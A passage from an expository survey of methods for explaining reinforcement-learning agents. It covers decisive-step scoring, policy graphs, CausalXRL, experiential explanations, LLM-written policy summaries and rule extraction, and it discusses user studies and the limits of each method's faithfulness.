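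The judgements were useful even though they were not direct measurements. Liu and colleagues used them to train a small agent, which completed 82.9% of its ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for an agent trained on final results alone.

### When a decision mattered and why the agent made it

None of these scores gives the agent's reason for an action. Suppose the delivery robot's junction has a buzzer that sounds whenever the lamp is red. One robot follows the lamp and another follows the buzzer. They always take the same corridors and earn the same rewards, so their recordings would be identical and EDGE would give both robots the same scores. StateMask would also rate the junction as important for both, because a random choice there would lower either robot's reward. An engineer would still need to know which signal each robot used, since the lamp might fail while the buzzer kept working.

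Pointing to the decisive step can answer some "why" questions. When Guo and colleagues asked 30 people which explanation better helped them understand why an agent had won or lost, 21 chose EDGE over a saliency map. "It missed the ball here" is a reasonable answer to that question, but it doesn't explain why the agent moved its paddle the wrong way. In another part of the study, people had to identify the better of two agents, and 11 of the 15 who saw EDGE's explanations succeeded, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw saliency maps.

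Knowing which steps mattered can still help researchers find the reason. In one version of You-Shall-Not-Pass, the blocker had learned to beat the runner by falling over on purpose, which somehow made the runner fall too. EDGE gave high importance to the steps around the blocker's fall in games the runner lost. Guo and colleagues suspected that seeing the blocker distracted the runner, so they hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, and the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. Researchers could locate the problem from the importance scores, but they needed a separate experiment on the runner's inputs to support an explanation.

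Du and colleagues found that reading what a language model wrote, instead of running the experiment, is an unreliable way to tell which steps mattered. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for an error, in similar words. The first check didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable models that read such reasoning picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score the measurements would allow. Training a model for this task helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong, and much less when it was right.

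## CausalXRL: one graph for all episodes against one graph for each moment

Finding a decisive step shows an engineer where to look, but not what the agent was building up to. A graph can show this by linking each situation to the ones that tend to follow it, though a single box or arrow may condense thousands of different moments.

### Abstracted Policy Graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the Abstracted Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and expects a similar return. Arrows connect each node to the nodes that may come next and are labeled with the probability of each transition. A reader can follow them to see where an action usually leads.

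They tested the method in PrereqWorld, a simulated workshop where an agent makes items one at a time. Some items need others as parts, and making them usually uses up the parts. A state is a list of the items in stock, and the agent loses 1 point at each step until it makes the target item. In an example with eight items, the target is item 1, which needs items 2 and 3. One node covers every state where items 2 and 3 are in stock but item 1 is not, and the agent always makes item 1 there. Each of the other five items may or may not be in stock, so this node covers 32 possible states.

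The algorithm builds the graph from recorded steps:

1. Discard any step where the current policy would act differently, and sort the rest into groups by action.
2. In each group, score every feature by how much it affects the expected return.
3. Take the highest score in any group and split that group in two, for example into states with and without item 4.
4. Repeat until no score is above a chosen threshold.
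5. Count where the steps in each group led, and use the proportions as the arrows' probabilities.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the score is

$$I = \left|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0\right|\sqrt{p_1\,p_0}$$

Here *V̄*<sub>1</sub> and *V̄*<sub>0</sub> are the average expected returns with and without the feature, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of the group's steps with and without it.

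The graph keeps some of the reasons for single steps. The features used in the splits are the ones that matter in a given state, since changing any of them would move the state to another node. In worlds with 15 items, graphs built from 10% of the states correctly sorted features into important and unimportant more than 93% of the time. The graphs also stayed small, and their number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items as the number of possible states rose from 32 to over a billion.

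### What a shared node hides

Suppose the delivery robot carries parcels to two doors. It always starts by going straight ahead, then turns left for door A or right for door B. The routes are equally long, so the first move has the same value for both doors, and the algorithm puts all these states in one node. If half the parcels are for each door, the arrows out of the node show a 50% chance of turning each way. But the turn isn't random in any single delivery, because the robot reads the address on the parcel.

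States with very different values can also share a node. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to 1 in PrereqWorld and describe it as a limit on how much changing one feature should alter a state's expected return, but the square root in the formula makes the real limit looser. A feature present in half of a group's steps can change the return by 2 points without causing a split, and one present in 1% can change it by about 10. A rare emergency could therefore share a node with routine states if the agent takes the same action in both.

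Topin and Veloso acknowledge that when the environment is partly random, the probability on an arrow is an average that may not be exact for any particular state in the node. The graphs predicted the agent's later actions correctly in PrereqWorlds without randomness, but in random ones their accuracy fell steadily for actions further in the future. Topin and Veloso think averaging is the likely cause.

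One remedy is to show how much the decisions inside a node differ. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges equivalent states from repeated runs of language-model agents and scores each node by the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there. In one ALFWorld task, ten runs with 60 actions became a graph of 11 states. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed and the first node scored 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and acted identically from there, so the nodes from that point on scored 1.

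These scores depend on which actions count as the same. "Go to" commands made up 41–60% of the steps in ALFWorld. When Ma and colleagues counted these commands as the same action regardless of destination, the scores became worse at predicting which tasks an agent would complete.

Splitting nodes more finely would preserve more differences but make the graph harder to read. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes reliability and interpretability as goals that tend to conflict. Graphs can be unwieldy even without finer splits. The baseline graphs built for teams of agents in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) had between 265 and 1,274 nodes.

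### Estimating influences in a strategy game

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws arrows between quantities instead of between situations. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. The trained agent plays blue, and the bot that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition plays red. Bases produce Workers, and Barracks produce Light, Heavy and Ranged fighters. A Heavy does the most damage but must be next to its target, while a Ranged unit can attack from three squares away.

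The full state of the game contains 6,912 numbers, 27 for each square of a 16 × 16 map. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with counts that experts had suggested, such as the number of blue Workers or red Barracks. The counts are much easier to understand, but they leave out where the units are and how damaged they are. The researchers also recorded only the moments when a count changed, so an army could march across the map without adding anything to the data.

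For each pair of counts, they trained a model to predict how one would change by the next stored moment, given the other count and all the remaining ones. They used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and also estimate how uncertain the total is. To find the influence of count *j* on count *i*, they changed only *j* and compared the predictions:

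$$\tau_{ji} = f_i(\text{high } j,\ \text{other counts}) - f_i(\text{average } j,\ \text{other counts})$$

"High" means one standard deviation above average. If the model predicted 0.1 extra Ranged units with an average number of Barracks and 0.4 with a high number, the estimated effect of Barracks on Ranged units would be +0.3.

Many counts rise together as a game goes on, which could make unrelated counts look connected. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the models the elapsed time, but left it out of the graphs for single moments so that nobody would misread it.

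Calling these effects causal assumes that the data include everything relevant, which is doubtful when positions are missing. An attack on blue's base might prompt the agent to build Ranged units and also bring red Heavies within reach of blue's other defenders. The model could then attribute red's losses to the new Ranged units, even if the other defenders caused them.

### Which arrows enter the global graph

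The global graph summarises all the recorded episodes. Zhang and colleagues calculate many sampled effects for each pair of counts and draw an arrow only if nearly all the effects have the same sign, meaning that the 2.5th percentile is above zero or the 97.5th percentile is below zero.

With 1,000 sampled effects, 980 positive and 20 negative ones would produce an arrow that doesn't show the 20 exceptions, while 970 positive and 30 negative ones would produce no arrow. An influence that is strongly positive early in the game and strongly negative later would also produce no arrow, so a reader couldn't tell it apart from an influence that doesn't exist or one the model was too uncertain about.

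The rule is strict to keep false arrows out, but it can also remove true ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs they got when the central 90%, 95% or 99% of the effects had to share a sign. Moving from 90% to their usual 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue Bases to blue Workers and from red Barracks to red Heavies. Both arrows match the rules of the game, in which Bases produce Workers and Barracks produce Heavies. They may have disappeared because a player with a Base or Barracks doesn't always use it to produce those units.

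Zhang and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule. It sorts the effects into clusters by their size and the circumstances in which they occur, then adds an arrow if the effects in at least one cluster are consistently positive or negative. An influence that changed sign halfway through the game could form an early cluster and a late one, which would restore its arrow. The arrow alone still wouldn't show when the influence was positive, so a reader would also need to see the clusters. Testing several clusters also makes a false arrow more likely.

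Such a division has made explanations more accurate outside reinforcement learning. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) explains a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days, so one average curve for the time of day describes neither pattern. An explanation with one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and using separate curves for different circumstances raised this to 90.2%.

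A summary of many episodes can also account for when things happen. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made small random changes to an agent's actions and measured the effect on its total reward. Their model learns separate weights for each feature at each time step. For a robot that plays table tennis, it linked high rewards to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low rewards to swinging forward too early. The same arm position could therefore help or hurt depending on the moment, and CausalXRL's strict rule tends to drop this kind of influence. Their explanation still describes what makes episodes succeed in general, not why the agent chose a particular action.

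### One graph for one moment

CausalXRL's local graphs use the same trained models, but set the other counts to their values at the chosen moment. An arrow again appears only if nearly all its sampled effects share a sign, but the samples now concern only that moment. An influence that changes sign during the game can therefore appear as a positive arrow early on and a negative one later. Each arrow also shows the average effect as a number, which the global graph leaves out.

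In the example that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a blue Worker is building a Barracks while red already has one and is producing a Heavy. The local graph contains these arrows:

- More blue Barracks lead to more blue Ranged units.
- More blue Ranged units lead to fewer red Heavies.
- More blue Heavies also lead to fewer red Heavies.
- Blue Ranged units and blue Heavies each reduce the number of the other.

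The last item is two arrows that form a loop. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off in what the agent produces. The arrow from Ranged units is stronger, at −0.88 compared with −0.55. They conclude that building a Barracks, then Ranged units, is a promising way to weaken red. In the game that followed, a Ranged unit from the new Barracks did destroy a red Heavy. They also simulated building more blue Heavies instead, and one of those destroyed a red Heavy too.

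The global graph is less reliable for understanding this trade-off. It includes both arrows of the loop at the 95% level, but neither at the 99% level. Even at 95%, it has no numbers to show which arrow is stronger.

The two simulated outcomes agree with the local graph, but they are weak evidence for it because anyone who knows the rules might expect more fighters to mean fewer enemy Heavies. A stronger test would compare many predicted effects with what happened when the researchers changed the counts.

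A graph of one moment might help explain why the agent is building a Barracks, but not a single action, such as why a particular Worker moved left. Zhang and colleagues note that one arrow may combine the effects of many simultaneous actions by both players. Some arrows, such as those between two red counts, may mainly reflect how the opponent plays.

According to a lay summary on its conference page, *CausalXRL* gives "the reasons behind specific decisions". The paper itself more cautiously describes the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, meaning simpler models that should behave similarly, and states that they are not intended to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

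### Predicting the agent's actions

To check how closely the local graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes in each of four environments and added the agent's action to the graph as a variable. They predicted the action separately from each variable with an arrow to it, then combined the predictions, giving more weight to stronger arrows. For comparison, they used a linear model and a decision tree that predicted the action directly from the state.

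| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | Local graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The local graphs did best in three of the four environments, with their largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite, while the decision tree did best in the simplest environment. This suggests that the local graphs capture much of what the agents do.

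It is less clear how much the arrows contributed to this result. Each prediction came from a flexible model that could also use some variables without arrows to the action, so it might have beaten a linear model or a single tree even if some arrows were wrong. The test also left out moments when the graph had no arrows pointing to the action and so offered no explanation for what the agent did.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a graph shows the right reasons either. In the example with the lamp and the buzzer, a graph with an arrow from the lamp would perfectly predict the actions even of the robot that follows the buzzer.

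### What eight experts made of the graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs with eight experienced players of real-time strategy games. The players first watched a clip of MicroRTS, wrote down the influences they noticed and compared their notes with the global graph. Later they used local graphs to predict what would happen next, and then rated both kinds of graph from 1 to 5.

| The explanation... | Global graph | Local graphs |
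| --- | --- | --- |
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Was satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

With only eight people, the difference in understanding amounts to one person rating one point higher. The other differences are larger, and the missing numbers on the global graph may explain part of them. One expert approved of leaving the numbers out because "aggregated effects can be misleading when feature correlations are not monolithic", but thought readers might still want a general idea of each arrow's direction. Another valued the global graph because finding the same strategies without it would normally take a lot of time and observation.

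The local graphs could still need explanation, even with numbers on them. The loop between Ranged units and Heavies at first confused the expert who had warned about aggregated effects. After the experimenter explained it, the expert said that seeing a trade-off instead of a contradiction required comparing the sizes of the two effects.

In the prediction task, the experts answered 8 out of 8 questions correctly with local graphs and 4 out of 8 without them. Each expert worked under both conditions, with different questions. If each answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four did better with the graphs and none did worse. If the graphs made no difference, all four differences would favor the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for firm statistical comparisons and present the results as exploratory.

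The questions may also have favored people who had a local graph. For example, one question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies. People with a local graph could look for an arrow from red Heavies to a blue unit, while people without a graph had to work out the answer from other information.

That other information consisted of SHAP values and earlier states of the game, which people with local graphs could not revisit. Neither condition included the global graph, so the experiment doesn't show whether a graph of one moment helps people predict behaviour better than a graph of all the episodes.

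## Experiential Explanations and SySLLM: accounts of behaviour in words

One of the experts who tested CausalXRL needed help to interpret a loop of two arrows. Most people find sentences easier to follow, so several groups explain agents in words. But words also make it easier to claim too much. An arrow only links two quantities, while a sentence can attribute a plan, a fear or a habit of checking for walls to the agent, even if nothing in the policy corresponds to it.

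### Keeping track of where the rewards came from

Training merges all of an agent's rewards into one expected return. A robot that lost points near a staircase will rate that route lower, but its Q-values contain no record that the stairs were the reason. The agents in Septon and colleagues' study avoided this problem by learning a separate Q-value for each source of reward. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues (2022) leave the agent unchanged and train extra models alongside it, which they call *influence predictors*.

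Each predictor learns about one source of reward *c*, such as the goal or the stairs, from the steps the agent takes during training:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

This is a standard way to learn Q-values, except that each predictor receives rewards only from its own source and ignores their sign. A high value means the source is close, whether it is good or bad.

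In the first experiment, set in a simple grid world called MiniGrid, the predictors had a discount factor of 0.5 and the penalty for a dangerous object was 1 point. A perfect predictor would therefore give a danger an influence of 1 when it is one move away, 0.5 at two moves and 0.25 at three. The maximum in the formula assumes that the agent heads straight for the danger, so the influence measures how near the danger is, not how likely the policy is to run into it. The agent's own discount factor was 0.99, so it looked much further ahead than the predictors meant to explain it.

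### Two answers to the same question

A user might ask why the agent went up instead of down. The system simulates two trajectories, one the agent would choose and one that starts with the user's suggestion. It can then give an aggregated explanation or a more detailed one.

For the aggregated explanation, the system averages each influence over all *T* steps of a trajectory:

$$\bar{U}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_c(s_t,a_t)$$

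It compares the two trajectories and gives the first of these reasons that applies:

1. Dangers have more influence on the user's route.
2. The goal has less influence on it.
3. It costs more.
4. It ends with a lower reward.

In one MiniGrid example, the explanation is that going down would take the agent close to dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer".

The detailed explanation covers only the action in question and the next five steps. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used it in the open-world game Crafter, where they trained an agent to dig for a diamond. The agent had 15 influence predictors, including ones for collecting wood, killing zombies and health.

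The table shows an aggregated and a detailed explanation of why this agent collected wood in a sparse forest and not a dense one. The aggregated explanation is invented and follows the MiniGrid template. The detailed one paraphrases an example from the paper.

| Form | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Aggregated | If the agent goes to the dense forest, it will pass through regions influenced by zombies. The sparse forest feels safer. |
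| Detailed | The agent needed wood and got it from the sparse forest. Its next priorities were a table, a stone pickaxe and stones. In the dense forest, it would have had to think about a wooden pickaxe, fear for its health and avoid zombies. |

The detailed answer shows what the wood was for, which the aggregated one leaves out. Its order of events still isn't reliable, since a player must collect stone before making a stone pickaxe. The word "fear" is also a loose translation of a number that measures how strongly changes in health influence a state.

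The average hides how close a route comes to danger at each step. Suppose one route is 4, 3, 2, 3 and then 4 moves from a danger, and another stays 3 moves away for all five steps. With perfect MiniGrid predictors, the first route's influences are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the second's are all 0.25. Both average 0.25, although only the first route comes within 2 moves of the danger. Five more steps far from any danger would roughly halve the first route's average, so a route can look safer just because it is longer.

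The detailed form avoids this kind of averaging but omits everything after the fifth step. The predictors themselves contain more information than either text. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues plotted the Crafter influences over time, an achievement's influence rose until the agent completed it and then dropped immediately, so a reader could follow the agent's progress from one sub-goal to the next.

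### A study of the aggregated form

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the aggregated explanations on 81 people in MiniGrid. Each participant saw three maps and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. On the first map, the researchers chose which coloured object was dangerous only after the participant had answered, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. The same object stayed dangerous on the other two maps. After each prediction, participants saw the agent's choice, and three of the four groups also received an explanation.

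| Explanation | Predicted both later maps correctly | Found the explanation useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. People rated the experiential explanations easier to understand than either alternative, and more complete and satisfying than the heatmap. They did not rate the experiential explanations highest for trust.

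The experiential explanations named the dangerous object, which was enough for people to predict the agent's choice on the later maps. The Q-value explanations gave two numbers, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, and people had to work out for themselves what caused the difference. The study therefore shows that people learned something general about the agent from the explanations, but not that they understood any one choice in depth. One participant asked what made the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares.

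Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test the detailed form in a comparable way. For Crafter, they report only an automatic check of the predictors, so we don't know whether people learn more from the detailed text than from the aggregated text.

In that check, Experiential Explanations added up the influences, counting the bad ones as negative, and compared the total with the agent's estimate of its return. The error averaged about 3% over nine test runs. That may not be small enough to trust the separate influences, because the diamond was worth 50 points and every other achievement added or subtracted at most 1 point. When the agent is about to collect the diamond, 3% of the total is about 1.5 points, which is more than the reward for making a pickaxe. Errors in two predictors can also cancel out in the total.

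In a more direct check in MiniGrid, the action with the best combined influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was above 0.1. In the remaining cases, an explanation based on the influences would have favoured an action that the agent didn't take.

### From recorded episodes to one summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, use a language model to describe an agent's whole policy instead of answering a question about one choice. *From Actions to Words* presents a later version of their method, which works in five steps:

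1. Run the trained agent for several episodes. The researchers used 50 in MiniGrid and 5 in Crafter, where episodes are much longer.
2. Translate every observation and action into text using hand-written rules. One entry might record that the agent faces a locked door, has a key to its left and turns left. The record also includes the reward so far.
3. Give the record to a language model with a description of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns, efficiency and the agent's field of vision.
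4. If the record is too long, split it into parts, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries.
5. Generate several candidate summaries and represent each one's meaning as a list of numbers. Choose a candidate at a middling distance from the average, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest ones too specific.

The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models.

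Single decisions can be lost at several points. The instructions call for recurring patterns, so the model is less likely to mention something that happened once. A long game is also summarised in two rounds, and an unusual decision could be left out in either.

The record contains no Q-values, action probabilities or anything else from inside the policy network. One of the two delivery robots follows the lamp and the other follows the buzzer, but without this information the language model could only guess which signal each one used. If the rules for translating observations left out the buzzer, the summary would probably attribute both robots' behaviour to the lamp.

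### Agreement with experts

To check the summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students with experience training agents. For each agent, three of the students watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into separate points and calculated two scores.

*Recall* is the share of an expert's points that also appear in SySLLM's summary. *Precision* is the share of SySLLM's points that the expert agrees with, including points the expert hadn't thought of but accepted when asked. A partial match counts as half. For example, if an expert accepts seven of ten points, partly accepts two and rejects one, precision is 0.8.

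Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839. The 2025 paper had reported 0.814 and 0.819 for the six agents in MiniGrid. Precision was lowest, at 0.769, for an agent that dodges moving obstacles. It was highest, at 0.929, for an agent that acts at random in Crafter, perhaps because an agent with no strategy was easier to describe correctly.

Experts didn't always notice the same things. For one agent, SySLLM's summary had a recall of 0.50 against one expert's summary and 0.92 against another's.

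These are good scores for describing general patterns of behaviour. However, the experts had only watched the agents, so they couldn't verify claims about what happened inside the policies. If an expert and the language model gave the same wrong reason for a habit, precision would go up. All three experts did reject one claim about an agent's internal processing, that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

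### Preferred to videos, but no better for recognising agents

Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied clips from moments when the agent's choice matters most. They analysed answers from 192 of the 200 people they recruited. The study's three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see far ahead, another saw only a 3 × 3 square of cells, and the third acted at random.

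In the first task, participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a written summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. The written summary received higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Watching the video first may have favoured the written summary, because participants then had little to gain from more clips, and one of the eight questions asked whether the summary offered insights that weren't apparent from the video.

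In the second task, participants saw either a written summary or a set of clips, then chose which of three short videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance. The 2025 paper describes people with written summaries as performing "equally well or better", but neither format was consistently ahead, and the differences were not statistically significant for any of the three agents.

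For the agent with the narrow view, people who had read the summary were significantly more confident in their answers than people who had seen the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

The two tasks measured what people preferred and whether they could recognise an agent, and the experts had judged whether the summaries described an agent's general behaviour correctly. None of these tests covered why an agent took a particular action.

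Some participants believed they had received that kind of explanation anyway. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that the "summary explains why". Another felt that the text had revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", including a rule for turning right at walls. The language model had inferred that rule from the agent's movements and had never seen its code.

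### Reasons that the record doesn't support

The 2025 paper includes a full summary of the agent that could see far ahead. Experts gave the summary a precision of 0.864, the highest in MiniGrid. Much of it is plausible, such as the observation that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door once it identifies one. But at least three statements don't fit what the researchers report about the agent.

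The summary refers to 70 episodes, but the record contained 50. The language model may have taken the 70 from the limit of 70 steps per episode.

It also describes a "limited perception range" and suggests that the agent must move closer to distant objects to detect them, although the agent could see every cell in front of it. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they told the model to work out the agent's field of vision and mentioned that the agent might not see the whole grid. The researchers had deliberately given another agent a narrower view, but its summary includes almost the same claim, that its immediate field of vision heavily influences its decisions.

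Finally, the summary suggests that variation in the agent's routes might help it to "discover and adapt to new optimal paths". The agent had already finished training and could no longer learn from anything it discovered, so the summary, though fluent, offers a purpose that the policy could not have had.

One summary from an old language model doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and a current model might avoid all three. But even a better model couldn't identify the agent's reason from a record that fits several reasons equally well. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) warns that fluent explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and that summaries become harder to check for faithfulness as they become more abstract.

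### A test in which the reasons were known

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the CausalXRL group) tested explanations of single actions. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the real reason for every action and could check whether an explanation matched it.

Their method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain an action, it follows the tree's branches for the current state and collects the conditions along the way. For example, the conditions might be that room 3 is unexplored and room 4 is explored. A language model then turns these conditions into an explanation.

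The main experiment used a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Under the Rescue policy, the engineer clears rubble as soon as it appears, while under the Search policy it explores every room first. In some states, both policies choose the same action. For instance, if the engineer moves east towards both rubble and an unexplored room, someone who sees only that move can't tell which one it is heading for.

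The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in such states. An expert checked 20 explanations for each percentage.

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Rescue | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to assume, reasonably, that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people, but this was wrong whenever the agent was following the Search policy. Giving GPT-4 recorded examples of the agent's behaviour did not correct this mistake. SySLLM also relies on recorded behaviour, but it uses many complete episodes and describes the policy as a whole, which should make a strategy such as exploring first easier to spot.

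Even with the decision tree, GPT-4 identified the specific goal of the action in only 35% of the ambiguous states for the Search policy. It often identified that the engineer was exploring but not the engineer's destination.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with those based on recorded behaviour, and 4 times as high as with no explanation. Explanations based on recorded behaviour therefore seem to have made predictions worse than no explanation did. People did not predict significantly better with explanations written by a human expert than with those based on the tree.

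Yet people showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those based on recorded behaviour. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably identify false statements in the explanations. The 75.5% preference for SySLLM is therefore weak evidence that its summaries are accurate.

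Zhang and colleagues caution that their own method isn't guaranteed to reveal the agent's real reasons either. A decision tree can imitate a policy while relying on different inputs. The policies here were probably easier to imitate than a neural network would be, because the researchers had written them as rules.

### Turning explanations into rules

A statement such as "I take the short corridor when the lamp is green" is specific enough to test. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts written explanations into rules and compares the rules with the agent's behaviour.

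Terra and colleagues' system uses a language model only to interpret the user's question, such as "when will you uptilt?" for an agent that controls phone antennas. The system then finds the recorded steps in which the agent took that action, converts each measurement into a level such as low or high, and groups similar steps together. A template turns the most common conditions into text. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for writing the text, but the models left out some information and made mistakes.

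To convert the text into rules, they give each condition a weight. In the version that worked best, the weight is the share of matching steps in which the agent took the action. If the robot took the short corridor in 90 of 100 steps with a green lamp, the weight would be 0.9. In a new state, the rules output the action whose matching conditions have the highest total weight.

| Check | What the researchers measure |
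| --- | --- |
| Coverage | The share of recorded states that no condition describes |
| Conflicts | The number of conditions that appear under more than one action |
| Fidelity | How often the rules choose the same action as the agent |
| Performance | The reward when the rules control the agent |

The results depended heavily on the task. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the best rules matched about 94% of the agent's actions and got the car to the top in some episodes. In CartPole, the rules matched 73% of the actions on average but earned only 17% of the highest reward in the experiment. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can ruin an episode. A description can therefore match most of an agent's steps but miss the ones that keep the pole upright.

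Including rare situations also made the rules describe common ones less accurately. When Terra and colleagues used only the most frequent 70% of the steps in each group, the rules matched 67% of the agent's actions but failed to cover 4% of the recorded states. Using all the steps covered every state but reduced the match to 63%. Some of the rare situations left out of the first version may have been critical.

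High rewards don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. In the antenna task, a simple set of rules matched 70% of the agent's actions and earned 98% of its reward. A more detailed set matched 80% of its actions but earned only 91% of its reward. The second set would be better for understanding the agent, though an operator who wanted to replace it might choose the first.

Researchers could check parts of a SySLLM summary in a similar way. To test a claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key, they could count how often it does so when a key is visible. The claim that an agent shows "awareness of environmental hazards" would be harder to test, because many rules could keep it away from lava.

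Even a rule that matches every recorded action might not give the agent's reason, as with the two delivery robots. To tell the robots apart, someone would have to turn the lamp red while keeping the buzzer silent, then run each robot's real policy and see which corridor it takes. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on their Crafter agents.

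## Temporal Policy Decomposition: putting the time back into an agent's expected rewards

Running a policy on a changed state shows which action it takes there. Letting the policy continue also shows what that action leads to, and when. An agent that learns Q-values already estimates the future reward from each action, but each estimate is a single number that leaves out when the rewards arrive.

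### A Q-value is already a summary

A Q-value adds up discounted rewards over time and averages over everything that might happen, so different futures can have the same Q-value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 8.1 now and a reward of 10 two steps later both give a Q-value of 8.1, because 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. An even chance of 16.2 or nothing now also gives 8.1. An explanation of a single action in a single state can therefore lose the order of events, even before it is averaged with explanations of other decisions.

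In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95, and the table shows the discounted reward at each step.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
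| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The two Q-values are close and don't show how much the routes differ. One route offers a single large reward at the end, and the other offers a steady supply of small ones. Both earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner. Reward decomposition would separate the coins from the chest but wouldn't show when the drone expects to reach either.

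### Comparing the agent's route with the user's

One way to recover the missing events is to simulate them. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for answering questions about a whole course of action. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

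The method turns the user's suggestion into a second policy, known as the *foil*. It does so by adding a bonus to the agent's own Q-values for the moves the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> holds the agent's learned values and *Q*<sub>*I*</sub> the bonuses. The bonuses shrink with distance *d* from the state where the question arose, in proportion to

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

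The setting σ controls how far the suggestion's influence extends. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 3σ it is about 0.0001, so by that point the foil follows the agent's normal policy again. Van der Waa and colleagues preferred this to forcing the agent through the user's exact moves, because the simulation shows how the agent itself would behave if it leaned towards the suggestion.

The published formula for the bonus seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the weight by the immediate reward for the user's move minus that for the agent's move. If the user's move has the lower immediate reward, the bonus is negative and makes that move even less attractive. Reversing the subtraction would fix this, but two moves with equal immediate rewards would still get no bonus, even if the agent strongly prefers one because of what happens later. A working version would probably have to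 compare Q-values instead.

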